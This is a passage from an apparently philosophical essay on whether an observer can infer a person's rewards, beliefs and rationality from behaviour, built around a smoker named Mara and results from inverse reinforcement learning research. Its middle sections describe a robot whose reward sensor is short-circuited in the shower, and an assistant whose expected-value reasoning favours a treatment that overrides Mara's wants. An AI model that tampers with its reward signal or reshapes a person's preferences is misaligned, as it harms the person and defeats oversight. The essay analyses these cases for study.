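So far we have assumed that the observer knows the discount factor and what Mara expects to follow from smoking. If he doesn't, the problem is much worse. On the cough account, Mara refrains only because the cough counts for −4 when she decides. It would count for the same if she discounted the next day by 0.25 and valued the cough at −16, since 0.25 × (−16) = −4. It would also do so if she kept the discount factor of 0.5, valued the cough at −16, and believed that smoking causes it only half the time. An impatient woman, a doubtful one and one who is neither could therefore all refrain, for apparently different reasons.

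Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting parameters. With ten kinds of evening and two actions, a policy consists of ten numbers, one probability of smoking for each kind. The policy depends on 201 unknown numbers: 20 rewards, a discount factor, and 180 independent probabilities of moving from one kind of evening to another. Ten known numbers can't determine all of these, so Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together from a policy without further assumptions.

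They also give a simple formula for a reward that always fits. To state it, we need to allow for noise, since people don't make the same choice every time. Economists usually attribute the variation to passing influences that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. Computer scientists often assume that the agent values some randomness for its own sake. In their standard forms, both approaches imply that the natural logarithm of the odds of one action over another equals the difference in their total values, divided by a number that measures the noise. If Mara smoked on three Fridays out of four, the odds would be 3 to 1. With the noise set at 1, smoking would be worth about 1.1 more to her than refraining, counting everything that follows from each.

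The formula sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. On Fridays, smoking gets log 0.75, or about −0.29, and refraining gets log 0.25, or about −1.39. The difference is 1.1, as it should be. Under the same rule, the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum. With these rewards, that sum is the total probability of her actions, which is 1, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0 and she never has a reason to think about tomorrow. This is the tonight-only account again, in a form that fits any policy in which every action has a nonzero probability. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted in this way.

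A common remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction that set the reward for leaving the story at zero. If the discount factor and the transition probabilities are also known, all the other rewards follow. Zero is plausible for someone who has put a story down, but less so for Mara, since refusing a cigarette has no downside for her at home and may be awkward among friends who smoke. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit her past behaviour perfectly, and the mistake may not appear until her circumstances change.

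Knowing the whole reward in advance makes it possible to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the direction of his serves then reveals how he thinks each direction affects his chances. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that Anderson and colleagues have also rejected the hypothesis that servers are equally likely to win the game whichever direction they choose, as they would be if they mixed their serves according to game theory.

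A server who could win more often by serving differently must be misjudging his chances or failing to act on what he knows. The researchers can set aside the possibility that he wants something else only because tennis scoring gives players a known goal. If Mara smokes when it seems bad for her, we first have to consider that she may want something other than what we assumed.

### Watching the same person twice

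Cao and colleagues ask how much a second environment can add. They start with an agent who follows the noisy rule and an observer who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the amount of noise and the complete policy. In a single environment, the observer can assign any values to the states, and exactly one reward will then yield both those values and the policy. So if the states are ten kinds of evening, the observer can choose ten numbers freely.

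They then prove that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently and the agent has the same reward in both. Either no reward fits both policies, or the reward is fixed except for a constant added throughout. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

Suppose Mara follows the noisy rule on the evening in the table, with the noise at 1. Smoking is worth 1 less than refraining, so she smokes about 27 per cent of the time. Once she has the lozenges, she will smoke about 95 per cent of the time if the cough account is right, but still about 27 per cent if the tonight-only account is right. On the cough account, the value of smoking rises from −1 to 3 because the cough no longer lowers it by 4. With a discount factor of 0.5, this means the cough has a value of −8 the next morning. The noise also fixes the unit of value, which Amin and Singh had to leave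 open, because someone who rarely makes a given mistake must care more about avoiding it.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, so Mara's ten kinds of evening give 20 unknowns across two environments. One number always remains free, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour, so the equations have to determine the other 19. Whether they do depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factors. Even when the condition is met, Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward if the two environments only just differ enough.

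Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards can't be learned from behaviour, however many environments we use. This happens whenever the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If Mara likes dry evenings 5 points more than wet ones, a dry evening adds those points whether she smokes or not. She can't bring about a dry evening, so the preference never affects what she does. The same is true of her ten kinds of evening if the calendar determines which kind she gets. We could then watch her smoke for years and never learn whether she prefers evenings with friends to evenings alone.

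This hardly matters for predicting whether she will smoke. It would matter if she were thinking of moving to a drier town, because she would have some control over the weather. Jeffrey's theory avoids this gap by starting from how she ranks every proposition, including "it will be dry tomorrow". But the extra information has to come from somewhere other than her choices, most likely from asking her.

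The assumption that she has the same reward in both environments is also questionable. A mouse probably wants the cheese as much in a new maze as in the old one, but a smoker who buys lozenges, changes jobs or moves house may come to want different things. If no single reward fits both of her policies, the observer learns that either her reward has changed or she isn't optimising, but not which.

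### Agents who change their minds

All these results assume that a person discounts by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that much research in the behavioural sciences supports hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Only a constant factor guarantees that a person's plans stay the same as time passes.

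In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. To a hyperbolic discounter who hasn't yet bought the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive agent doesn't foresee that her preference will change, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never joins.

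Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents, and find an adapted form of reward shaping. They also prove a more worrying result for all three types of agent, with some noise in their choices, in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps. Suppose we use the inferred reward and a constant discount factor to work out what would be best for the person, and this factor differs from the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. Then for any reward she might have, another reward produces exactly the same behaviour but makes a different policy optimal.

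Suppose that on the four evenings Mara smokes, a cigarette with friends is worth 5, the cough is still worth −8, and she still counts the next morning at half. Smoking with friends is then worth 5 − 4 = 1, so she smokes. If she were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, and she ought to refrain on these evenings as well as the other six. On the tonight-only account, a cigarette with friends is worth 1 and the cough nothing, so she ought to go on smoking however patient she is. If we want to help her act as she would if she were more patient, we can't tell from her behaviour whether to offer the cigarettes or hide them.

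The result concerns one environment at a time, so an observer might still use the lozenge to tell the two accounts apart. But Skalse and Abate leave open which of their three types people most resemble, and an observer who has to guess the type will find it harder to learn from a second environment. For example, a woman who walks past the gym every day may be a sophisticated agent who would love the results but knows she would never go, or she may just dislike exercise.

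## When the agent's rationality is unknown as well

The observer of the woman outside the gym had only three types of agent to choose from, each with an exact rule for turning wants into actions. Nobody has such a list for real people, who forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation in their own ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if an observer knows nothing in advance about how rational a person is, her behaviour alone doesn't narrow down her wants at all. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations won't help him.

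They describe a person by her reward function R, which takes values between −1 and 1, and her planner p, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. The planner of someone prone to cravings returns a policy that includes some smoking even when the reward function penalises it. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π, and form a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π.

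Armstrong and Mindermann also suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in states she never reaches. He can then predict everything she does, so he learns nothing by watching her for longer. Speaking is an action, so her policy also covers what she says. The only unknown is how to divide the policy into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

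### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem has two parts. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove this, we can choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function we give it. If π is Mara's policy, this planner returns it whether we give it the reward function of a woman who loves cigarettes or of one who loathes them.

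The second part is that any planner that can return π is compatible with π for some reward function. This is true by definition, and it means a policy rules out very few planners. Mara's policy rules out a planner that makes people smoke every evening no matter what they want, but it doesn't rule out one that makes them do the opposite of what they want.

The cough lozenges were informative only because the observer knew how Mara turned wants into actions. Without that knowledge, her response to them is another part of her policy, and for any reward function there is a planner that produces that response along with the rest of her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity about the planner to the two kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished. They consider it worse than either, because watching the person in many environments may not resolve it.

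They construct three decompositions that they call degenerate, because one component contains all the information about the person and the other contains almost none. They also define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, their negatives fit it equally well.

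The table applies these constructions to Mara, who refrains on six kinds of evening and smokes on four. It also includes the craving account and its negative.

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every action | Returns her actual policy for any reward | It would have no reason to do anything |
| Greedy | 1 for what she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Help her refrain on the six and smoke on the four |
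| Anti-greedy | −1 for what she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get her to smoke on the six and refrain on the four |
| Craving | 1 for refraining and 0 for smoking on all ten | Picks the highest reward on the six, smokes on the four regardless | Keep her from smoking on all ten |
| Negative of craving | −1 for refraining and 0 for smoking on all ten | Picks the lowest reward on the six, smokes on the four regardless | Get her to smoke on all ten |

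All five decompositions predict the same behaviour on every kind of evening. The greedy one looks sensible only because it happens to resemble the account on which Mara smokes when she wants to and talks of stopping to please her family. The same construction would assign a desire to walk into lamp-posts to a woman who keeps walking into them.

### How badly an assistant could go wrong

If an assistant can't tell which of these reward functions is Mara's, it could still try to act in a way that isn't too bad under any of them. The usual measure is regret, which is the value the assistant loses under a given reward function by not acting in the best way for that function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a limit on how far regret can be reduced from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

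Everitt and colleagues studied artificial agents that receive a faulty reward signal. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. If the robot knows nothing about which readings are faulty, it can't conclude that it should get out of the shower and bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. An observer who sees Mara's actions but knows nothing about her planner is in much the same position.

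The theorem is that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Suppose that on each of ten evenings the assistant can either hide Mara's cigarettes or offer her one. If she wants to stop smoking, hiding them is worth 1 and offering one is worth −1. If she wants to smoke, the signs are reversed. In both cases the best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest possible regret is 20.

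An assistant that always hides the cigarettes has a regret of 0 if Mara wants to stop, but 20 if she wants to smoke. One that hides them on five evenings and offers them on the other five scores 0 in both cases, so its regret is 10 whichever she wants. No policy can guarantee a smaller regret. If M is the best total for some reward function, m the worst, and v what the assistant's policy achieves, its regret is M − v. For the opposite reward function, the best total is −m and the assistant gets −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so the larger one is at least (M − m)/2.

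This bounds the worst case and doesn't imply that the bad reward function is at all likely. But if the assistant assumes nothing about how Mara turns wants into actions, it has no grounds for calling any reward function unlikely.

The problem is more serious if the assistant can change Mara herself. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that machine-learning systems may already show people manipulative advertisements and then wrongly infer from their purchases that they like the products. Suppose a treatment would make Mara smoke contentedly every evening. Her complete policy covers what she would do with and without it, and at least two decompositions fit that policy. In the first, the treatment changes what she wants and she goes on acting rationally. In the second, her wants stay the same and the treatment makes her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides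 a person's wants if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret for her reward function. By this test, the treatment overrides Mara's wants in the second decomposition but not in the first.

Even an assistant that thinks the second decomposition far more likely might give Mara the treatment. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 5 on both decompositions, while treating her is worth 100 on the first, because her new wants are easy to satisfy, and 4.5 on the second. If the assistant gives the first decomposition a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected value of treating her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, which is more than 5. If Mara isn't fully rational to begin with, the assistant has another reason to take over, since it could make her better at getting what she wants.

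A referee for NIPS, which accepted the paper, complained that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound and that transferring it to preferences took little work (NIPS, 2018). This complaint seems fair. The referee thought the important new contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising, because an agent that makes no assumptions has no connection between what it observes and what it wants to know. Such theorems are called "no free lunch" theorems, after a result that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Researchers usually get around them by assuming that simple hypotheses are more likely than complex ones, a version of Occam's razor. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that this assumption favours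 some search methods over others if there are enough options to search, although the advantage may not be large. We might hope that the same assumption would also favour Mara's real wants over the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row are simple because a short program can print them, while a million random digits are complex because the program has to contain more or less all of them.

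Their argument compares the complexity of each decomposition with that of the policy. Given a program for a compatible planner and reward function, a short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward function produces the policy. So the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest decomposition. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions are enough to build any of the degenerate decompositions. For example, the greedy one needs a reward function that checks whether an action is the one in the policy, and a planner that loops through the actions and keeps the one with the highest score. So the degenerate decompositions can't be much more complex than the simplest one.

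How much "a few instructions" adds depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any decomposition into one of the degenerate ones, or into its own negative, never adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. In such a language, each degenerate decomposition of a policy is at most c longer than the shortest decomposition (their Proposition 7). If the shortest decomposition of everything Mara does took a million bits and c were 100, the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions would each take at most 1,000,100 bits.

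According to Proposition 8, the complexity of a decomposition and that of its negative differ by at most c in a c-reasonable language. This is because taking the negative adds at most c to the complexity, and taking it again restores the original. If the craving account of Mara is true, then an account on which she longs to smoke every evening and plans perversely is about as simple as the true one.

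Two programs that are "about as simple" could still differ substantially in probability. On the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities, each additional bit halves the probability, so a difference of ten bits makes one hypothesis about a thousand times more likely than another. The NIPS referee made the related complaint about an earlier draft that, if the constant is large, a huge number of decompositions are within that distance of the shortest, so it isn't remarkable to be one of them. The referee asked for an upper limit on the constant, and the published propositions still don't give one. But this worry is weaker for the negative of a decomposition. A programmer can often turn a planner that looks for the highest score into its negative by replacing "highest" with "lowest", which hardly changes the length of the program and may even make it shorter.

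A reversed reward function needn't come with a perverse planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with an example from poker. Alice has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants the money and judges by the odds, she will call because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges by his confidence, she will call because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, and calling is sensible under both.

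If we could examine the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would be evidence beyond her policy, like the brain scan a realist about Mara's desires hopes for. But we would first have to know which of her brain states stand for the cards and which stand for Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we could watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows what Bob holds, but that we make many assumptions about people whenever we interpret them this way.

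### Is the sensible explanation a complex one?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate decompositions are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the decomposition we would recognise as correct. Armstrong and Mindermann believe they are shorter, but have not proved it. Their Conjecture 9 is that a decomposition people would find reasonable is not close to the shortest. By "reasonable" they mean that it matches human judgements about who is being rational and when. They don't define the term more exactly because they think an exact definition would probably solve the whole problem.

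They have three reasons for believing it. One is that a reasonable decomposition has to contain a lot of detail about people's mistakes. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A decomposition of a particular buyer's policy has to include how strong this bias is in her, and whether it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate decompositions need no such detail, because Mara makes no mistakes on the indifferent and greedy ones and is always wrong on the anti-greedy one.

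Another reason is that people's judgements about rationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles for which many people break a standard axiom of rational choice. The subjects disagreed about what the rational choice was, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even someone who knew everything Mara does couldn't say which of her cigarettes were mistakes without also knowing whose judgement to follow and when it was made. That extra information should make a reasonable decomposition longer than the policy.

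Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of working out people's real goals from their behaviour, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this failure suggests but does not prove that no simple method exists.

### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

A weak point of the argument is that it depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct decomposition of Mara's policy, while every other decomposition needs an enormously long program. Applying Occam's razor in this language would immediately reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and say that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. But the designer would have to know what Mara wants before writing the language, so the answer would come from the designer and not from Occam's razor.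 A more ordinary language might favour the correct decomposition by luck, but nobody has given a reason to expect it.

Counting running time as well as length when we measure simplicity may not help. The greedy decomposition is slow because its reward function has to run Mara's whole policy once for every action it scores. But Armstrong and Mindermann reply that counting running time doesn't affect the indifferent decomposition, whose planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. They also show that the other two are nearly as fast as the policy if the planner can read the program that computes the reward, since it can then find the policy inside and run it directly. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three standard cases, but it would still allow a decomposition that uses the indifferent construction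 on some of Mara's evenings and the greedy one on the rest.

The most serious objection is that the conjecture may be false. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces everything Mara does first computes what she wants and then applies her particular habits of thought to it. The degenerate decompositions would then have to contain that program plus a few instructions, so they would be slightly longer than the correct one. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove about the three degenerate cases. The correct decomposition could be extremely complex and still be the shortest, provided every other way of producing the same behaviour is at least as complex.

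Physics seems to support the objection. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate explanation would be that the universe began as empty space, and that the only law is a complete list of everything that happened afterwards. The shortest version of this explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the history, just as with Mara. Nobody has found the complete laws of physics either. If Occam's razor works in physics despite these problems, it is unclear why they should stop it from working on people.

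One answer is that physicists can often leave such a question open. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, describes a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity, so an engineer can use either and get the same numbers. But two decompositions that predict the same behaviour can lead an assistant to do opposite things.

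This answer is incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had started differently, and a law that is just a list of events can't be used to work that out. The better answer is that physicists can test whether the same law holds under many starting conditions, for example by dropping a ball from different heights. But Mara's observer sees only the one policy that her planner produces from her reward function. He never sees what the planner would do with a different reward function, and by assumption he has seen everything else.

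The correct decomposition also has to specify which of Mara's actions are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information. If a short program could work it out from her behaviour, including it would add almost nothing to the decomposition's complexity, and the objection might succeed. But people disagree about what is rational even when they agree about what someone does, which suggests that there is no such program. The conjecture therefore seems more likely true than not, though the objection is right that it remains unproved.

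None of this affects Proposition 8. Even if the correct decomposition were the shortest, its negative would be only slightly longer, and an observer who relied on simplicity would have to judge whether Mara wanted to stop or to smoke from that small difference alone.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Asking Mara what she wants doesn't get around the result. Saying "I want to stop" is one of her actions, and under some planners, people say the opposite of what they want. Most of us would assume that she is usually honest about what she wants, which is itself an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that what people think they want can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

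Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what is rational or worth wanting that can't be learned from observation alone. They compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity are obvious candidates for these assumptions, and the next section considers whether they rule out the degenerate decompositions.

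It matters a great deal which mistakes these assumptions allow. In a comment on the post about angels, a reader imagines an assistant that treats someone's coffee drinking as a mistake, because the person would rather not need coffee. Another assistant, which could predict the same behaviour, might treat never having tried heroin as a mistake, since anyone who tried it would soon act as if they wanted more.

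Economists have long made a normative assumption of their own. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, people choose rationally, so their choices show what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation in many cases, but object that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

Economists who drop the assumption have difficulty separating mistakes from unusual tastes. Suppose a man bets on heads whenever a fair coin has landed tails three times in a row, and accepts worse odds to do so. He may wrongly believe that heads is now due, or he may enjoy betting on heads after a run of tails. If we assume that he only wants money, we can infer from his choices that he has a false belief. If we assume that his beliefs are correct, we can infer from the same choices that he has a strange taste. We would probably conclude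 that he has a false belief, and so try to protect him from these bets, but the bets alone don't justify that conclusion.

### Learning biases from data

Researchers who want to learn from imperfect people usually begin with a short list of possible mistakes. Evans and colleagues did this in their experiments with the donut shop and the vegetarian café. Their model inferred the walker's preferences and biases together, but only because they had specified in advance what form ignorance and temptation could take. Others have added biases such as risk aversion. Each of these models leaves out any mistake its designers didn't think of.

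A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work based on two assumptions. The first is that people are close to noisily rational, so a flexible planner can start from there and adjust to fit what they do. The second is that we can train the planner on examples before using it to infer unknown rewards, which is easiest in tasks where we already know the goal, as with tennis players who want to win. But the biases that make a player serve in the wrong direction may be very different from the ones that make Mara smoke.

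Skalse and Abate report that Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tested a method in 2019 that learns the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and found that it had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out such a method, because it concerns observers who learn both at once from a single stream of behaviour. The method avoids the theorem by making an extra assumption about people, and it will fail if that assumption is false.

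### How wrong can a model of behaviour be?

Any practical model of how people turn wants into actions will be partly wrong. If a slightly wrong model always led to only slightly wrong conclusions, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would matter less, because we could choose a plausible planner and accept a small error. Skalse and Abate, whose results on discounting were discussed earlier, have worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate.

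They consider three models. In one, people always act optimally. The other two are versions of the noisy rule described earlier, and differ in whether people account for their own future noise when judging how good an action is.

If the observer models the person as optimal and the person departs from that model in any way, the observer has no guarantee that the reward function he infers leads to the right actions.

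The noisy model in which people ignore their own future noise does better. Suppose the observer knows the environment and the discount factor and wants to learn only which actions are best for the person. Skalse and Abate prove that he will succeed as long as she has some chance of taking every action and the best actions are the ones she takes most often, even if the exact probabilities don't match the model. She could, for example, take the best action 80 per cent of the time and otherwise act at random.

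Suppose refraining is best for Mara on a Friday. If she smokes on 30 per cent of Fridays, the observer will correctly infer that refraining is best, even if the model's formula doesn't predict that figure, but if she smokes on 90 per cent of them, he will wrongly infer that smoking is best. So this model gives the right answer when she lapses occasionally, but not when she usually gives in to a craving. On the craving account, Mara's four smoking evenings are cases of the second kind.

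An observer may also need to rank all the possible policies, for instance because the best one isn't available. In that case, both noisy models tolerate only errors about the amount of noise.

Mistakes about the discount factor can be much worse. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the two rank policies. They prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee that the reward he infers is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one. The only exception is an environment where actions make no difference to what happens next. The same holds if he is wrong about what actions lead to.

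Reward shaping, which moves reward from one time to another, explains why. Suppose Mara's discount factor for the next day is 0.51, but the observer assumes it is 0.5. From her behaviour on an evening when she usually refrains, he infers that smoking is worth 1 less than refraining. One reward function that fits gives smoking −1,001 tonight and 2,000 the next morning, since −1,001 + 0.5 × 2,000 = −1. But with Mara's actual discount factor, smoking is worth 19 more than refraining, since −1,001 + 0.51 × 2,000 = 19, so an assistant that used this reward function would encourage her to smoke. These numbers are implausibly large, but her behaviour gives the observer no reason to prefer smaller ones.

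Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy. A woman who slightly prefers smoking behaves almost exactly like one who slightly prefers refraining. If the amount of noise is 1 and smoking is worth 0.01 more to her than refraining, she smokes about 50.25 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, about 49.75 per cent. A tiny error in counting her cigarettes can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The mistake does her little harm in this case, because she hardly cares whether she smokes. But Skalse and Abate show that requiring every reward function to be of a certain size doesn't solve the problem, since shaping can add large numbers that have no effect on what she does.

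All these theorems are about the worst case. If we know something about what people could plausibly want, we may be able to exclude the reward functions that produce the worst cases. Skalse and Abate describe a deliberately artificial environment where every episode ends after two steps and only the ending carries a reward. An error about the discount factor does no harm there, because it has the same effect as an error about the amount of noise. They also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

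The observer can also be wrong about which options the person has. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If Mara refrained from smoking on six kinds of evening only because the shop was shut, an observer who thought it was open would conclude that she had decided not to smoke.

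## From theorems about rewards to indeterminacy about desires

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem resembles Quine's argument about translation, since in both cases incompatible accounts fit all the evidence. But the theorem is about what an observer can work out from a policy, whereas Quine and Davidson asked whether there is anything to work out. To get from the theorem to the conclusion that there is no fact about what Mara wants, we need something like this argument:

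1. A person's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of all her dispositions assigns to her.
2. Every policy has decompositions with opposed reward functions.
3. No further constraint on interpretation chooses among these decompositions.
4. So there is no fact about which reward function is the person's own.

The theorem proves only the second premise. The first is a view about what attitudes are, and the third is a claim about interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make that claim, because they think people can use shared assumptions to choose among decompositions.

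### If attitudes are inner states

A representationalist rejects the first premise. She can agree that two opposed reward functions fit Mara's policy equally well but say that at most one matches what is represented in Mara's head, so the theorem shows only underdetermination.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* reverses the argument by assuming from the start that there is a fact about what a person believes and wants. It asks whether someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce this fact using constraints such as charity. If the person's attitudes are definite but the constraints allow several interpretations, it concludes that interpretivism has failed. It makes an exception for attitudes that are themselves unsettled, such as someone's beliefs about where a cloud ends, because the correct interpretation should then be unsettled too. So a realist and an interpretivist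 could agree on the second and third premises, but the interpretivist would accept the conclusion, while the realist would deny it and therefore give up the first premise.

Interpretivists can also disagree about which facts the interpreter may use. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's has all the physical facts. Byrne thinks an interpretivist can allow some facts about what is inside a person's head, and discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke that might require them. In the example, a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a vast list of what a typical person would do given any history and stimulus. Peacocke says this body has no beliefs or desires, though Byrne finds that debatable.

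The Martian list is in effect a policy, and the indifferent planner acts by looking up the next action in it. Mara's brain presumably doesn't work that way. So if inner facts count, we already have a reason to reject the indifferent decomposition as a description of her, even though it fits everything she does.

### Would the brain or the program decide?

In a blog post about the theorem, Armstrong argues that even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not reveal what it wants. His example is an agent that can press either of two buttons, while an outside observer can press a third, X. The agent's full algorithm is to press the first button repeatedly, switch to the other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

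Armstrong suggests three natural reward functions for the agent. If it wants to press the first button as often as possible, X is like coercive brain surgery, because it makes the agent act against its wants. If it wants to press the second, X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. If it always wants to press whichever button it is pressing, X changes what gives it pleasure. The algorithm gives no reason to prefer any of these. One reader asked why the list didn't include a reward for pressing buttons of either kind, which would fit just as well.

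The example shows less than it seems to, because the algorithm is only a switch. It contains no values and doesn't compare options, and few people would expect there to be a fact about what it wants. Another reader made a similar point about people, arguing that if an agent wasn't built from a planner and a reward function, no decomposition into these parts is the true one, though some are more useful than others.

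Suppose instead that two machines press the buttons in exactly this pattern, and that each stores a number for each button and moves its arm towards the button with the higher number. In the first machine, pressing X swaps the stored numbers. In the second, pressing X leaves the numbers unchanged but crosses the wires to the arm. If we opened them up, we would probably say that X changes the first machine's goal and makes the second act against its goal. The machines have the same policy, so only their internal structure could justify describing them differently.

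The theorem doesn't rule this out. Armstrong supposes that the observer knows a person's "internal brain wiring", but he uses that knowledge only to establish what her policy is. A planner is only a function, so a planner-reward pair doesn't record how a brain carries out the calculation.

We still have to interpret what we find when we open the machines. Someone could call the stored numbers costs and claim that both machines start out seeking the higher cost. To reject this, we have to assume that whatever steers the arm towards a button counts as favouring that button. This assumption is very modest, but no wiring diagram contains it. It is harder to apply to Mara, because several systems in her brain may be steering her at once and nobody knows whether any of them stores a value for smoking on Fridays.

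AI researchers have a practical interest in this question. Chalmers proposes a programme of "propositional interpretability", which would explain what an AI system does in terms of its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

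*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses Quine's old problem to challenge this goal. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, the log will depend on choices the researchers made beforehand. The abstract concludes that the researchers must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set. It gives no example of two logs that satisfy the constraints equally well. The example of the machines with the stored numbers suggests that detailed knowledge of mechanisms could at least reduce the number of such ties.

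### Charity and the degenerate pairs

The third premise is the weakest, because charity is a further constraint and some decompositions are plainly uncharitable. But it is hard to say what charity requires. On the basic version of Williams's theory, as Pautz summarizes it in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the "most rationalizing" one, given a person's perceptual evidence and dispositions to act.

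We might take this to mean that the best interpretation is the one on which Mara falls short of her own wants as little as possible. We could then score each decomposition of her policy by how often she chooses the worse of her two options, as ranked by that decomposition's reward function.

| Decomposition | Kinds of evening, out of ten, on which Mara does the worse thing |
|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 |
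| Greedy | 0 |
| Craving | 4 |
| Negative of craving | 6 |
| Anti-greedy | 10 |

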